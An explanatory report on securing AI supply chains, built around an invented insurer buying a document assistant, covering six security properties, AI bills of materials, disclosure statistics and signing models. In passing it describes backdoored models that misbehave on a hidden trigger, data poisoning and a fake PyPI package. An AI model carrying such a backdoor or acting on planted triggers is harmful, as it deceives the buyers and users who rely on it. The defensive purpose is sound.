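# Security requirements for AI supply chains: integrity, availability, confidentiality, controllability, reliability and visibility

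## What an AI supply chain is and where the six properties come from

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations, components and processes that make an AI product, deliver it and keep it running. Few organisations that use AI build much of it themselves. A hospital or an insurer buys a product from a software firm, the software firm starts from a model that another company trained, and that company relied on text and chips that others produced. Security requirements are the conditions a buyer sets for what it receives through this chain. They fall under six properties: integrity, availability, confidentiality, controllability, reliability and visibility.

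Before the present wave of AI, governments and standards bodies worked on supply chain security for information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers, networks, software and the services around them. ISO/IEC's *Information security for supplier relationships* (2013), an international standard whose third part deals with ICT supply chains, explained that a buyer can see into the practices of its direct supplier, and possibly of that supplier's supplier, but no further. This difficulty still drives work on the subject. *Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), a draft from NIST, the US federal standards institute, offered federal departments and agencies guidance on finding, assessing and reducing ICT supply chain risks.

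Guidance specific to AI supply chains is recent. The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, an open industry project, approved *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) in June of that year. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published joint guidance with agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It updated the guidance in March 2026.

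### A document assistant and its suppliers

For example, an insurance company might buy a document assistant for its claims staff. A claims handler uploads a policy and some letters, asks whether the policy covers a water damage claim, and gets an answer with page references. The insurer and its suppliers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.

The product is built around a language model, a program that computes likely continuations of a text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from already trained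 weights and uses a narrower set of examples, in this case a few thousand insurance documents with questions and good answers.

The software firm that sells the assistant downloaded a model that someone else had trained, then fine-tuned it. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights under its licence. The firm could instead have used a hosted model, which a supplier runs on its own machines and customers reach over a network through a programming interface (API).

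In each handover on the way to the claims handler, one organisation acts as supplier and another as consumer:

| What changes hands | Supplier | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Text for training, some of it with human labels | Publishers, dataset compilers, labelling firms | Model developer |
| Chips and servers | Hardware makers | Cloud provider |
| Computing time for training | Cloud provider | Model developer |
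| Libraries for training and running models | Software projects, through package repositories | Model developer and software firm |
| Weights of the base model, under a public licence | Model developer, through a model-sharing platform | Software firm |
| Computing time for running the assistant | Cloud provider | Software firm |
| The finished assistant, as an online service | Software firm | Insurer |
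| Claims documents and staff questions | Insurer | Software firm |

In the last row, data flows from the insurer to the software firm. The insurer has to hand over its customers' letters to use the assistant, and if the firm fine-tunes its next version on them, the insurer becomes a supplier of training data. ISO/IEC observes that a buyer's risk grows with the access it gives a supplier to its information and with its dependence on what the supplier provides. The insurer is exposed to the software firm in both ways.

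"Supplier" and "consumer" are roles in a single handover, and most of the companies in the table have both. The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the information and communication technology supply chain risk management* (2018) (GB/T 36637) describe this generally: an organisation that buys from the one upstream is also a supplier to the one downstream. Under the guidelines, a supplier may also be another department of the buyer's own organisation, and the handover need not involve payment.

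Open-weight models do not fit these definitions well. CIIPA's *关键信息基础设施供应链安全要求* (2024), a Chinese standard on supply chain security for operators of critical infrastructure, defines a supply chain as a series of organisations in continuous supply relationships under service or purchasing agreements. The software firm's only link to the developer of its base model is a public licence that the firm did not negotiate, and the developer may not know that the firm exists. Standards bodies differ on who counts as a supplier in open-source work. ISO/IEC includes open-source suppliers and distributors among its ordinary supplier types. The Standardization Administration of China's *Security requirements for software supply chain* (2024) counts code hosting platforms and organisations that build products on open-source code as suppliers, but excludes the open-source community itself. Under that rule,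 a company that releases weights would presumably be a supplier, as would the platform that distributes them, but the volunteers who cleaned one of the training datasets would not. Nobody could then address a requirement to the volunteers, although their mistakes would still affect the claims handler.

If the software firm had chosen a hosted model, it would not have needed its own computers to run it. The suppliers in several rows of the table would still exist, but they would be hidden behind one supplier's API. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre found in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that organisations that adopt AI through such services may have little or no view of how the model was developed, which data went into it or how the supplier maintains it.

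### The components

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists what passes along the AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

Data includes the text used in the first round of training and the knowledge bases an organisation keeps for later retraining. Software includes development frameworks, libraries and anything else the system needs during its life. The agencies mostly refer readers to existing security practice for infrastructure and hardware, since AI runs on broadly similar machines. They add that specialised AI chips have their own drivers and firmware, which attackers can also target. Third-party services range from cloud data storage to a contractor who develops and runs the entire system.

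The last item, third-party services, overlaps with all the others. A hosted model combines a model, its training data, software, infrastructure and hardware in a single purchase. A buyer who records it only as a "third-party service" in an inventory leaves out those components. It helps to go through the list for every service and ask whose model, data and machines it uses.

Others divide the chain differently. The Coalition for Secure AI uses four parts: data, infrastructure, models and applications. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre use five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; an "AI core" of data, algorithm and model; deployment; and integration and user interfaces. The five-layer scheme suits the document assistant because it has a separate layer for most of the software firm's work: the screen that claims handlers see, the connections to the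 insurer's systems, and the filters on what the assistant may answer. In the agencies' list, all of that falls under software. For purchasing, though, the agencies' six kinds are easier to use, since each corresponds roughly to something a supplier sells.

### The six properties

Integrity means that a component is what its maker released, and that nobody has altered it or its behaviour without authority. When the software firm downloads the base model, it can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash that the developer published. If they match, the file arrived intact. An attack at the end of 2022 broke integrity for users of PyTorch, a common library for building models. Attackers uploaded a package named "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. The package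 imitated a genuine PyTorch component and stole data from the machines of people who installed it.

Availability means that a consumer can get a component or service when it needs it, and can keep getting it in the future. Availability is maintained if an AI assistant keeps answering from another data centre when one fails. It can also fail far up the supply chain. In 2018 TSMC, a leading maker of AI chips, suffered a ransomware attack that, according to Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, came in through an outside IT provider. Ransomware makes machines or files unusable, which can stop a factory from making and shipping chips.

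Confidentiality means that only those authorised by the owner can access data, weights and other secrets. The insurer has confidentiality if nobody outside the agreed group can read the claims letters sent to the software firm's servers. Meta lost it in 2023, when its LLaMA model leaked onto public platforms, including GitHub and Hugging Face.

A party has controllability if it can decide how a product is used, changed, stopped or replaced. The insurer has control over change if it can stay on the old version of the software firm's product until it has tested the new one. It loses that control if the firm releases the new version overnight and withdraws the old one, even if the new version is better. Leaving a supplier is also a form of control. In the Plexal and Oxford study, 28% of participants reported that their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

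Reliability means that the product does its stated task at the stated level, consistently over time and across versions. An assistant is reliable in this sense if it finds the deciding clause in the same share of test cases in March as it did in September. An assistant that misreads marine policies because it was trained almost entirely on household policies is unreliable on marine claims, even if no one has attacked it.

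Visibility means a party can find out what is in the chain, where it came from and what has changed. The insurer has some visibility if the software firm gives it an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in the product. Most buyers seem to have less visibility than they would like. In the same study, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. That is about 14 of the survey's 18 respondents, who came from 13 organisations, so the evidence is weak.

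One event can break several properties. The false PyTorch package was a failure of integrity, and what the victims lost through it was confidentiality.

### Where the properties come from

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the classical triad of information security. The triad originally applied to files, messages and records, so its terms need somewhat broader definitions to fit a supply chain.

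Integrity extends furthest beyond its usual meaning. A file can arrive exactly as its publisher released it and still contain behaviour that somebody planted earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate describes models with a backdoor, which misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input and perform normally otherwise. An exact copy of such a model passes every hash comparison. The definition above therefore covers unauthorised changes to a component's behaviour as well as to the component itself.

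Availability has to cover future supply as well as current uptime. The supplier of a service that is running today may go out of business next year, and the usual measures of uptime do not reflect that risk. The ISO/IEC standard does not address it either, because it excludes business continuity from its scope and refers readers to another standard.

Visibility comes from the same standard, whose scope begins with gaining visibility into dispersed, many-layered supply chains. ISO/IEC expects this to help buyers learn where their products come from and how suppliers make and run them, and, after a compromise, find out what may be affected and who was involved. The standard's glossary does not define visibility, but it defines two related terms, transparency (openness and accountability) and traceability (the ability to follow the activity of a person, process or component through the chain).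 In practice, a buyer who asks for visibility wants some of each.

The glossary's first entry is reliability, defined as the ability of a system and its parts to perform their mission "accurately and without failure or significant degradation". So a 2013 security standard already included a property that many engineers would assign to quality control.

Chinese standards cover controllability most fully, out of concern about dependence on foreign technology. China and Russia raised this concern at the United Nations in a proposed code of conduct for information security, which aimed to stop states from using their control of key technologies to weaken other countries' control over their own ICT. In the introduction to its 2018 risk guidelines, the Standardization Administration of China calls for stronger "security and control" of the ICT supply chain and warns that as suppliers spread around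 the world, customers understand the chain less and are less able to manage its risks.

A companion standard from the same year, the Standardization Administration of China's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (2018) (GB/T 36630.1), turns the idea into three rights of the user:

- data control: the supplier does not obtain the user's data without authorisation;
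- product control: the supplier does not operate or manipulate the user's product over the network without authorisation;
- product selection: the supplier does not exploit the user's dependence, for example by stopping reasonable technical support, forcing updates or maliciously interrupting supply.

This is a wider notion than controllability as defined above. The right over data is mostly a matter of confidentiality, and an interruption of supply is a failure of availability. The remaining idea, which the classical triad lacks, is that a supplier can wrong the user while acting entirely within its technical powers. The evaluation scheme that accompanies these rights also includes a score for a supplier's ability to keep supplying the product, which fills part of the gap that ISO/IEC left.

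No published document in English or Chinese appears to state all six properties together. The list combines properties from traditions that developed separately. ITU-T, the UN's telecommunications standards body, is preparing a standard, *Guidelines on AI system supply chain security management for telecommunications organizations* (2026), which it expects to finish in June 2028. It is unclear whether the standard will provide an agreed list, because it is still a work item and its summary stresses reliability and security without setting one out.

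### Three properties or six

One could object that half of a composite list is superfluous. On this view, visibility and control are only means to security. A buyer wants to know a product's components so that it can find the vulnerable one, but that knowledge protects nothing by itself. Reliability belongs to quality management, which has its own staff and methods. A quality test estimates how often a product fails on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for one input on which it always fails, so a high average score is weak evidence of security. A security team that has to treat every wrong answer as an incident will also have less attention left for intruders.

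The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mentions only confidentiality, availability and integrity when it describes what a malicious actor could do to a component. But it also says that effective risk management requires "full visibility" of AI systems and their supply chains, and its list of data risks begins with low-quality or biased data. The other entries in that list refer to a catalogue of attacks, while this one has a note that no intentional attack is involved.

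That entry points to the main argument for the longer list, which is that a buyer can be harmed without any attacker. Suppose the software firm updates the assistant. The files are genuine, the service stays up and no letter leaks, but the assistant now overlooks exclusions in older policies. All three classical properties hold, yet the insurer pays claims it did not owe. Although this could be called a commercial dispute, the Chinese controllability standard includes forced updates in a security evaluation, and ISO/IEC lists sloppy software development alongside malicious code among the causes of compromise.

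Security teams also have a practical reason to take responsibility for reliability, because a buyer often cannot tell an attack from a defect from the outside. The agencies note that a model may depart from its expected results because of poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the model or its data, or because of drift, which is a gradual, unintended change in performance. The insurer's staff see the same wrong answers in both cases and run the same test to detect them. A security team that leaves reliability to others loses one of its better ways to detect an attack.

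These properties are worth naming separately because they call for separate evidence. The triad could be stretched to cover these cases, and the agencies use the term "availability poisoning" for tampering that degrades a model's performance, as if a model that answers badly were partly unavailable. But if the insurer's contract asks for 99.9% availability, the software firm will measure uptime, and an assistant that gives wrong answers all day will pass as long as it stays online.

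Visibility is the hardest of the three added properties to defend on principle, because it is a means rather than an end. It stays on the list because the other five depend on it so heavily. For example, the insurer cannot ask for proof that its base model is unaltered if it does not know which base model it has. Whether the security or quality department owns the resulting requirements seems much less important, and organisations can reasonably differ on it.

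### From a property to a requirement

A requirement such as "The assistant shall be reliable" does not oblige anyone to do anything. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. A requirement can be verified only if it is specific enough that evidence could show it has not been met. It needs five parts: an object, a responsible party, a threshold, evidence and a consequence of failure.

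A reliability requirement for the document assistant might read as follows. Version 4.2 of the assistant (the object) finds the clause that decides the claim in at least 380 of 400 test cases (the threshold). The software firm is responsible for the result (the responsible party). The insurer picks the cases, does not show them to the firm, runs the test before acceptance and before any new version, and files the answers with the scores (the evidence). If a new version misses the threshold, the insurer keeps the old one, and if the firm has not fixed the fault within thirty days, the insurer may end the contract without penalty (the consequence).

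Each part of the requirement closes a loophole. Without a version number, the firm can present good results from a different release. Without a responsible party, it can blame the developer of the base model, with whom the insurer has no contract. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that working with third parties can leave responsibilities unclear and so create security gaps. If there is no threshold, the two sides will argue after payment over whether 350 is good enough, and if there is no agreed evidence, the insurer has only the firm's word. If there is no consequence, the firm can break the requirement without penalty.

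The form of the threshold depends on the property. For file integrity, the threshold is pass or fail, because a file's hash either matches the expected value or doesn't. For controllability, it may be a period of notice before a version becomes unavailable. Confidentiality may require a closed list of the people and places that the data may reach, and visibility may be measured by the share of components whose origin the supplier can document.

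Failures also need to be graded by their consequences, because some should rule out a purchase while others can be weighed against price or convenience. The Standardization Administration of China makes this distinction in its controllability evaluation. If a product fails a "priority" item, it scores zero overall and the evaluation stops, while "general" items are scored across development, supply and maintenance. It gives the example of a processor that might fail a priority item because its maker has lost an intellectual property case in court and has not properly dealt with the infringement.

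A product can meet a requirement even if the buyer chose the wrong one. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product meets its requirements, from validation, which confirms that it serves its specific intended use. If the insurer fills its 400 test cases with simple household claims, the assistant may pass 395 of them and still be of little use to the people who handle flood and shipwreck claims.

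The responsible party is the hardest of the five items to fill in when the model is open-weight. ISO/IEC intends each consumer to repeat the same steps with its own suppliers, so that requirements pass up the chain one link at a time. They stop at the base model, because the software firm accepted a public licence and has nobody to negotiate with. Either the firm takes responsibility for the base model as if it had trained it, and does its own testing to produce the evidence the developer never promised, or the insurer carries that risk.

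## Finding out what is in the chain: visibility

A consumer cannot set requirements for a component it does not know about, so work on the other five properties starts with an inventory. Suppose a model developer announces that one release of its weights contains a backdoor. If the insurer has a list of the models inside its products, it can look up the release and know within the hour whether it is affected. Without a list, it must write to every supplier, wait while they write to their own suppliers, and meanwhile decide whether to switch off a product that may be unaffected. France's national cyber security agency, ANSSI, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), lists faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches as a benefit of such an inventory.

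### Making an inventory

The insurer begins by listing components. Purchase records will show the document assistant but miss many other components. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe "grey zones" of the supply chain where nobody has clear control or responsibility. These zones include AI tools that staff use without permission, plugins that connect a model to other software, contractors who label training data, and build systems that automatically fetch packages from public registries. To find these components, the insurer has to ask its staff what they use and ask the software firm how it builds the product.

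The firm then needs to record the exact version of each component. For a downloaded model, that means the revision on the sharing platform and the hash of the file. It also matters whose copy the firm downloaded, because many people publish quantized copies of well-known models. These store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and they can behave slightly differently from the original. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them, and found that redistributed and quantized copies were prominent among the best documented, so good documentation is no sign that the firm has the developer's own release. For a hosted model, the firm records the model name that its software sends with each request, and whether that name refers to one fixed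 version or moves to the newest one.

Next, the insurer and the firm trace the dependencies upstream. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried this for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Libraries were easy to trace because programmers list them in a file that the installation software reads. Those files listed 6,089 library versions, which depended on another 2,773. Models and datasets were harder to trace, since only 2,008 of the applications named their models and only 308 named their datasets. To find more, the researchers had a language model read the descriptions of applications and models and checked its answers by hand, which brought the number of datasets to 2,406.

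The same researchers traced chains of fine-tuning, in which one model is fine-tuned from another that was itself fine-tuned from a third. They report that 42.8% of models rely on other models. The document assistant may have such a chain too. If someone else had already fine-tuned the "base model" the firm downloaded, there is another supplier, with its own training data, between the firm and the original developer.

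Some lines of the inventory will stay empty. For each gap, the insurer should record whom it asked, when, and what they answered, so that people can later tell an unanswered question from one that was never asked. The inventory should also be updated with each release, because a yearly review is too slow for a product that gets a new version every month. The firm should also update it when it changes a dataset, a hosted model or an outside service without giving the product a new version number.

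### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials puts this inventory into a form that software can read. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. The US cyber security agency, CISA, and its partners updated the general elements that an SBOM should contain in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, says that these elements apply to all software and come first, while AI systems and cloud services may need more.

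The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of additional elements for AI on 12 May. Cyber security agencies of the seven G7 countries wrote it in collaboration with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary. There are 50 of them, in seven groups called clusters:

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, version, data format name, data format version, author signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship |
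| System level properties | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input/output properties, intended application area |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
| Dataset properties | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |
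| Infrastructure | Software, hardware |
| Security properties | Security controls, security compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing |
| Key performance indicators | Security metrics, operational performance |

The metadata cluster describes the list itself. The list's author need not be the product's producer. If the insurer scans the software firm's product and writes its own list, the insurer is the author and the firm is the producer. "Generation context" records the stage of making the software at which the author drew up the list, since a list made from source code can differ from one made by examining the finished program. The signature identifies who signed the list and shows that nobody has changed it since, though the entries may still be wrong. In the two main forms of "dependency relationship", one component includes another or is largely derived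 from it, as a fine-tuned model is from its base model.

The system cluster covers the product as a whole. Its most useful elements for the insurer are data flow, which includes the outside services the assistant calls, and data usage, which can show what the supplier logs and whether it uses customers' data to improve the model. The insurer would learn from these two elements that the assistant sends parts of a claims letter to a web search service.

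Every model in the product has its own entry in the models cluster. The assistant probably has several models, such as a small one that finds relevant pages, a large one that writes the answer and a filter that screens it. The identifier lets software look the model up in databases. The description covers what the model can do, its known weaknesses and its lineage (the models it was derived from). "Properties" covers its architecture and size, and "input-output properties" covers details such as how much text it can take in at once. The training properties cover every stage from the first round of training to fine-tuning.

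The dataset cluster covers test data as well as training data. The provenance element records who contributed the data, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. The sensitivity element records whether the data contains, for example, personal information, medical records or copyrighted works.

The infrastructure cluster lists the firmware, runtime environments and other software needed to run the system, and links to a separate bill of materials for the hardware if one exists. The security cluster lists protective measures and any certificates, and links to the producer's security contact file and to known vulnerabilities. The last cluster contains measurements, such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time.

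The working group also considered an element for how much a system may decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. The omission matters little for an assistant that only answers questions. If the insurer later buys a system that can approve payments, it should ask for this information separately.

A shortened entry for the fine-tuned model in the assistant might look like this, with invented values:

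| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Claims Reader 4.2 |
| Model timestamp | 3 September 2026 |
| Model producer | Software firm (fine-tuning); model developer (first round of training) |
| Model description: lineage | Derived from the developer's base model, release 2, original precision |
| Model description: limitations | Weak on marine policies |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 9f2c 41…; SHA-256 |
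| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning on questions with model answers |
| Model licence | Firm's commercial terms; base model under the developer's public licence |
| Dataset 1: description and provenance | 4,000 insurance documents from two insurers, labelled by the firm's staff |
| Dataset 1: sensitivity | Personal data, with names removed |
| Dataset 2: description and provenance | Data for the first round of training; "web text", according to the developer |
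| Dataset 2: identifier and hash | Unknown |

The answer to the question about the backdoor would be in the lineage line. The limitations line suggests what to test, and the first dataset may prompt the insurer to ask whether the two insurers agreed to this use of their documents. The entry also shows that the firm can give details of its own fine-tuning data but has only two words on the developer's data, taken from a model card, the document that a developer publishes to describe a model.

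Two file formats are commonly used for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX. In CycloneDX, every item is a component with a type. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for a tool that checks AI bills of materials, describes a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a model card containing its training details, and a dataset as a component of type "data". Longer documentation is included as an external reference. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. It represents a model as an AI package and a dataset as a dataset package, connected by a relationship such as "trained on". The choice of format matters less to the insurer than whether its tools can read the file.

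### Fields that are hard to fill

Allan Friedman led the SBOM work at the US agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he said he liked a lot of the clusters but that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define in a specific, cross-organization fashion".

The elements support his point. Two competent people would get the same SHA-256 hash for the same file, but they would probably fill in "dataset statistical properties" quite differently. The G7 group suggests measures such as mean, median and skewness, which suit a table of house prices but are of little use for a trillion words of web text. "Security metrics" has a similar problem, because a robustness score depends on which attacks the tester tried, and the document specifies no test. Uptime is easy to measure, but it changes daily, so it fits badly into a list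 that the supplier reissues with each version.

The seven clusters are still useful, but a buyer should not treat the 50 elements as equally enforceable. The insurer can safely make a contract depend on identifiers, versions, hashes, lineage, licences and the list of outside services, because whether one of these entries is false does not depend on who judges it. It can ask for the rest as free text to help it choose tests.

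The G7 group states that an AI bill of materials is not enough to increase security along the supply chain, and that users need to connect it to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Such connections exist for libraries. Ma and colleagues drew 1,229 library issues directly from a public vulnerability database. They found no comparable standard resource for models, datasets or applications, so they searched user discussions on sites such as GitHub and sorted the complaints by hand, finding 325 issues for models and 18 for datasets. These low counts are weak evidence of how safe models and datasets are, because they include only problems that users wrote about. The insurer can have its scanner check library entries every night, but somebody has to read developers' announcements to check the model entries.

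### How much suppliers disclose

Few accounts from buyers describe how much of their supply chain they can see. The Plexal and Oxford figure of 78% comes from a small survey of people who were about to attend a workshop on the subject and may have been more aware of gaps than most.

The evidence is better on what the large model developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing time, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their practices when asked. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, using AI agents to help with the search. Companies could respond and clarify their practices during the scoring.

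The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and how people use the models after release. Several indicators match lines in an inventory: whether the company discloses the models its own is derived from, keeps a public change log, has a protocol for versioning and withdrawing models, and states whether customers receive a quantized model.

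The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates the decline in transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, the team revised the indicators, set a stricter standard for disclosure and scored four companies for the first time. Small falls, such as Google's six points, may be due entirely to the new scoring. Meta's fall of 29 points is harder to explain this way. Mistral's score fell by 37, but the company was also one of those without a report of its own. Some companies clearly disclosed less: AI21 Labs, for example, published the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

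Open weights are a poor guide to a company's openness about everything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open-weight models, but they scored 32 and 26. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers who ask questions have some influence over what companies disclose. The index covers only public information about each company's flagship model in 2025, and a large customer may learn more under contract.

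Most models on public platforms come from much smaller publishers. Several studies have counted what these publishers document on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) each cover nearly two million models. Erfan and colleagues studied models with more than 100 downloads, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most downloaded in January 2026.

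| Models on Hugging Face | Have a model card | State a licence | Name training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.9 million models | 67% | – | 7.1% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | – | 73% | 39% |
| 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | 85% | – |

The methods differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but popular models seem much better documented than the rest. A card may still contain very little, since the median length in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* is about 238 words and the shortest is 11 characters. For lineage, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 29.6% of models name a base model. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model to name, but the count cannot distinguish these from fine-tuned models whose makers left the field blank.

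Erfan and colleagues used a tool from OWASP, an open project on software security, to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials. The tool scores each bill's completeness out of 100, based on the share of fields filled in each of five categories, and deducts points for missing important fields. The mean score was 54.31. No bill scored below 46.60, because all 97,940 had the required structural fields filled in. A buyer that asks only for "a valid AI bill of materials" could therefore receive one for practically any model. Nearly all the bills had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

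Some of the worst figures in the study probably result more from the tool's limits than from publishers' omissions. The field for performance metrics was empty in every list, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 model cards from the same platform. Different samples cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so the tool must be failing to carry over information that the cards contain. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction may affect which fields appear. A consumer that generates a list automatically should check the empty fields against the card before blaming the supplier.

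They also found that 65% of models that link to a research paper name their datasets, compared with 35% of those without a paper, so a linked paper is a useful hint when choosing a base model. These counts all measure whether information is present, not how often it is true.

### Ignorance, refusal and false statements

An entry can be empty or unreliable for three reasons: the supplier does not know the information, will not disclose it, or gives false information. Each needs a different response.

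The software firm does not know what text its base model learned from, because the developer never published it. Pressing the firm harder will not produce the answer and may lead it to guess. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre note that outsourced collection and labelling can hide where data came from, so even the developer may not be able to trace a faulty label. The insurer can ask the firm to check with its own supplier. If nobody has the answer, the insurer has to decide whether tests can make up for the gap or whether the firm should use a better documented model.

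A supplier that knows the answer may withhold it for a reason, such as protecting a trade secret, and the insurer can offer to accept the information in confidence or through an independent assessor. Refusals are often not final. When the index team first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Evidently they had much of the information that was missing a year earlier and were willing to give it once asked in a structured way. If a supplier still refuses, the insurer at least knows that the answer exists and can make disclosure a condition of the next contract.

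False statements do the most damage because nothing appears to be missing. Some are deliberate, such as those made by the attackers Plexal and Oxford describe, who upload imitations of genuine models to a public hub. Others are careless, as when a publisher picks a permissive licence from a menu without checking the terms of the model or data it started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 93.4% of the 6,664 models in its supply chain sample had no licence file. A missing file does not prove that the stated licence is wrong, but it leaves the software firm with no text to check the licence label against. Asking the supplier more questions will not expose a false statement if the supplier repeats it. The insurer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the original developer's published hash or a signed record of provenance.

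The G7 document tells authors to write "unknown" when they lack a version number or have no access to a file, but it has no separate entry for information that a supplier withholds. The insurer can add one in its contract. A visibility requirement for the assistant might oblige the software firm to deliver a new list ten working days before each release, with the name, version, hash, producer and parent of every model, and the provenance of every dataset that the firm used itself. The firm marks any other missing entry as "unknown" or "withheld" and gives the reason. An assessor whom both sides accept then compares ten entries with the firm's files. If an entry is wrong, the firm must correct it before the release, and if the firm knew it was wrong, the insurer may end the contract. The firm should face no penalty for an honest "unknown" about the developer's data, since a penalty would give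 it a reason to make something up.

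## Checking that a model has not been tampered with: integrity

A consumer checking a model's integrity has to establish that the file is the one the maker released and that the model behaves as the maker intended. If the maker has published a hash or a signature, the consumer can check the file with a few minutes of computing. There is no comparably reliable test of the model's behaviour.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of component. "Symbolic" components, such as scripts and configuration files, follow written instructions, so an engineer can work out what they do by reading them. Weights are "trained" components, and nobody can infer their behaviour from inspection alone. Most integrity tools come from ordinary software, where nearly everything is readable.

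### Hashes and signatures

The bill of materials for the document assistant includes a SHA-256 hash of the fine-tuned model. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. If the hash of the software firm's copy of the base model matches the one the developer published, the firm can therefore rely on the copy being unaltered, as long as the published hash is genuine.

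If the published hash is on the same page as the download, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both, and the altered file will match the new hash. A hash also doesn't identify who made the file.

A digital signature solves the second problem and part of the first. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker can compute a new hash for an altered file but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

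The consumer still needs the right public key. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Under its instructions, customers download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, which contains the key, all from NGC. If an intruder controlled the site when a customer first did this, the customer could receive a false certificate that fits a false signature. It is safer to get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it. NVIDIA also advises customers to check the hash of the verification tool, which they install from PyPI, the repository that carried the false PyTorch package in 2022.

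### Signing and verifying a model of several files

Publishers usually distribute a large model as a folder containing the weights, split across several files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. An attacker can do damage by changing the configuration file or the tokenizer, even without touching the weights.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Publishers can use it with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service for signing software. With Sigstore, the software firm would sign Claims Reader 4.2, its fine-tuned model, as follows:

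1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the folder and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
2. The firm's training system presents a token from an identity provider, much as a person logs in to one website with an account from another. Sigstore's certificate authority returns a certificate that ties the signing key to this identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
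3. The tool signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can quietly alter or remove an entry.
4. The firm stores the signature file beside the model, with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

Anyone verifying the model later gives the tool the folder, the signature file, the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for that identity. The tool recomputes every hash, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Verification still works long after the certificate has expired, because the proof from the log remains available.

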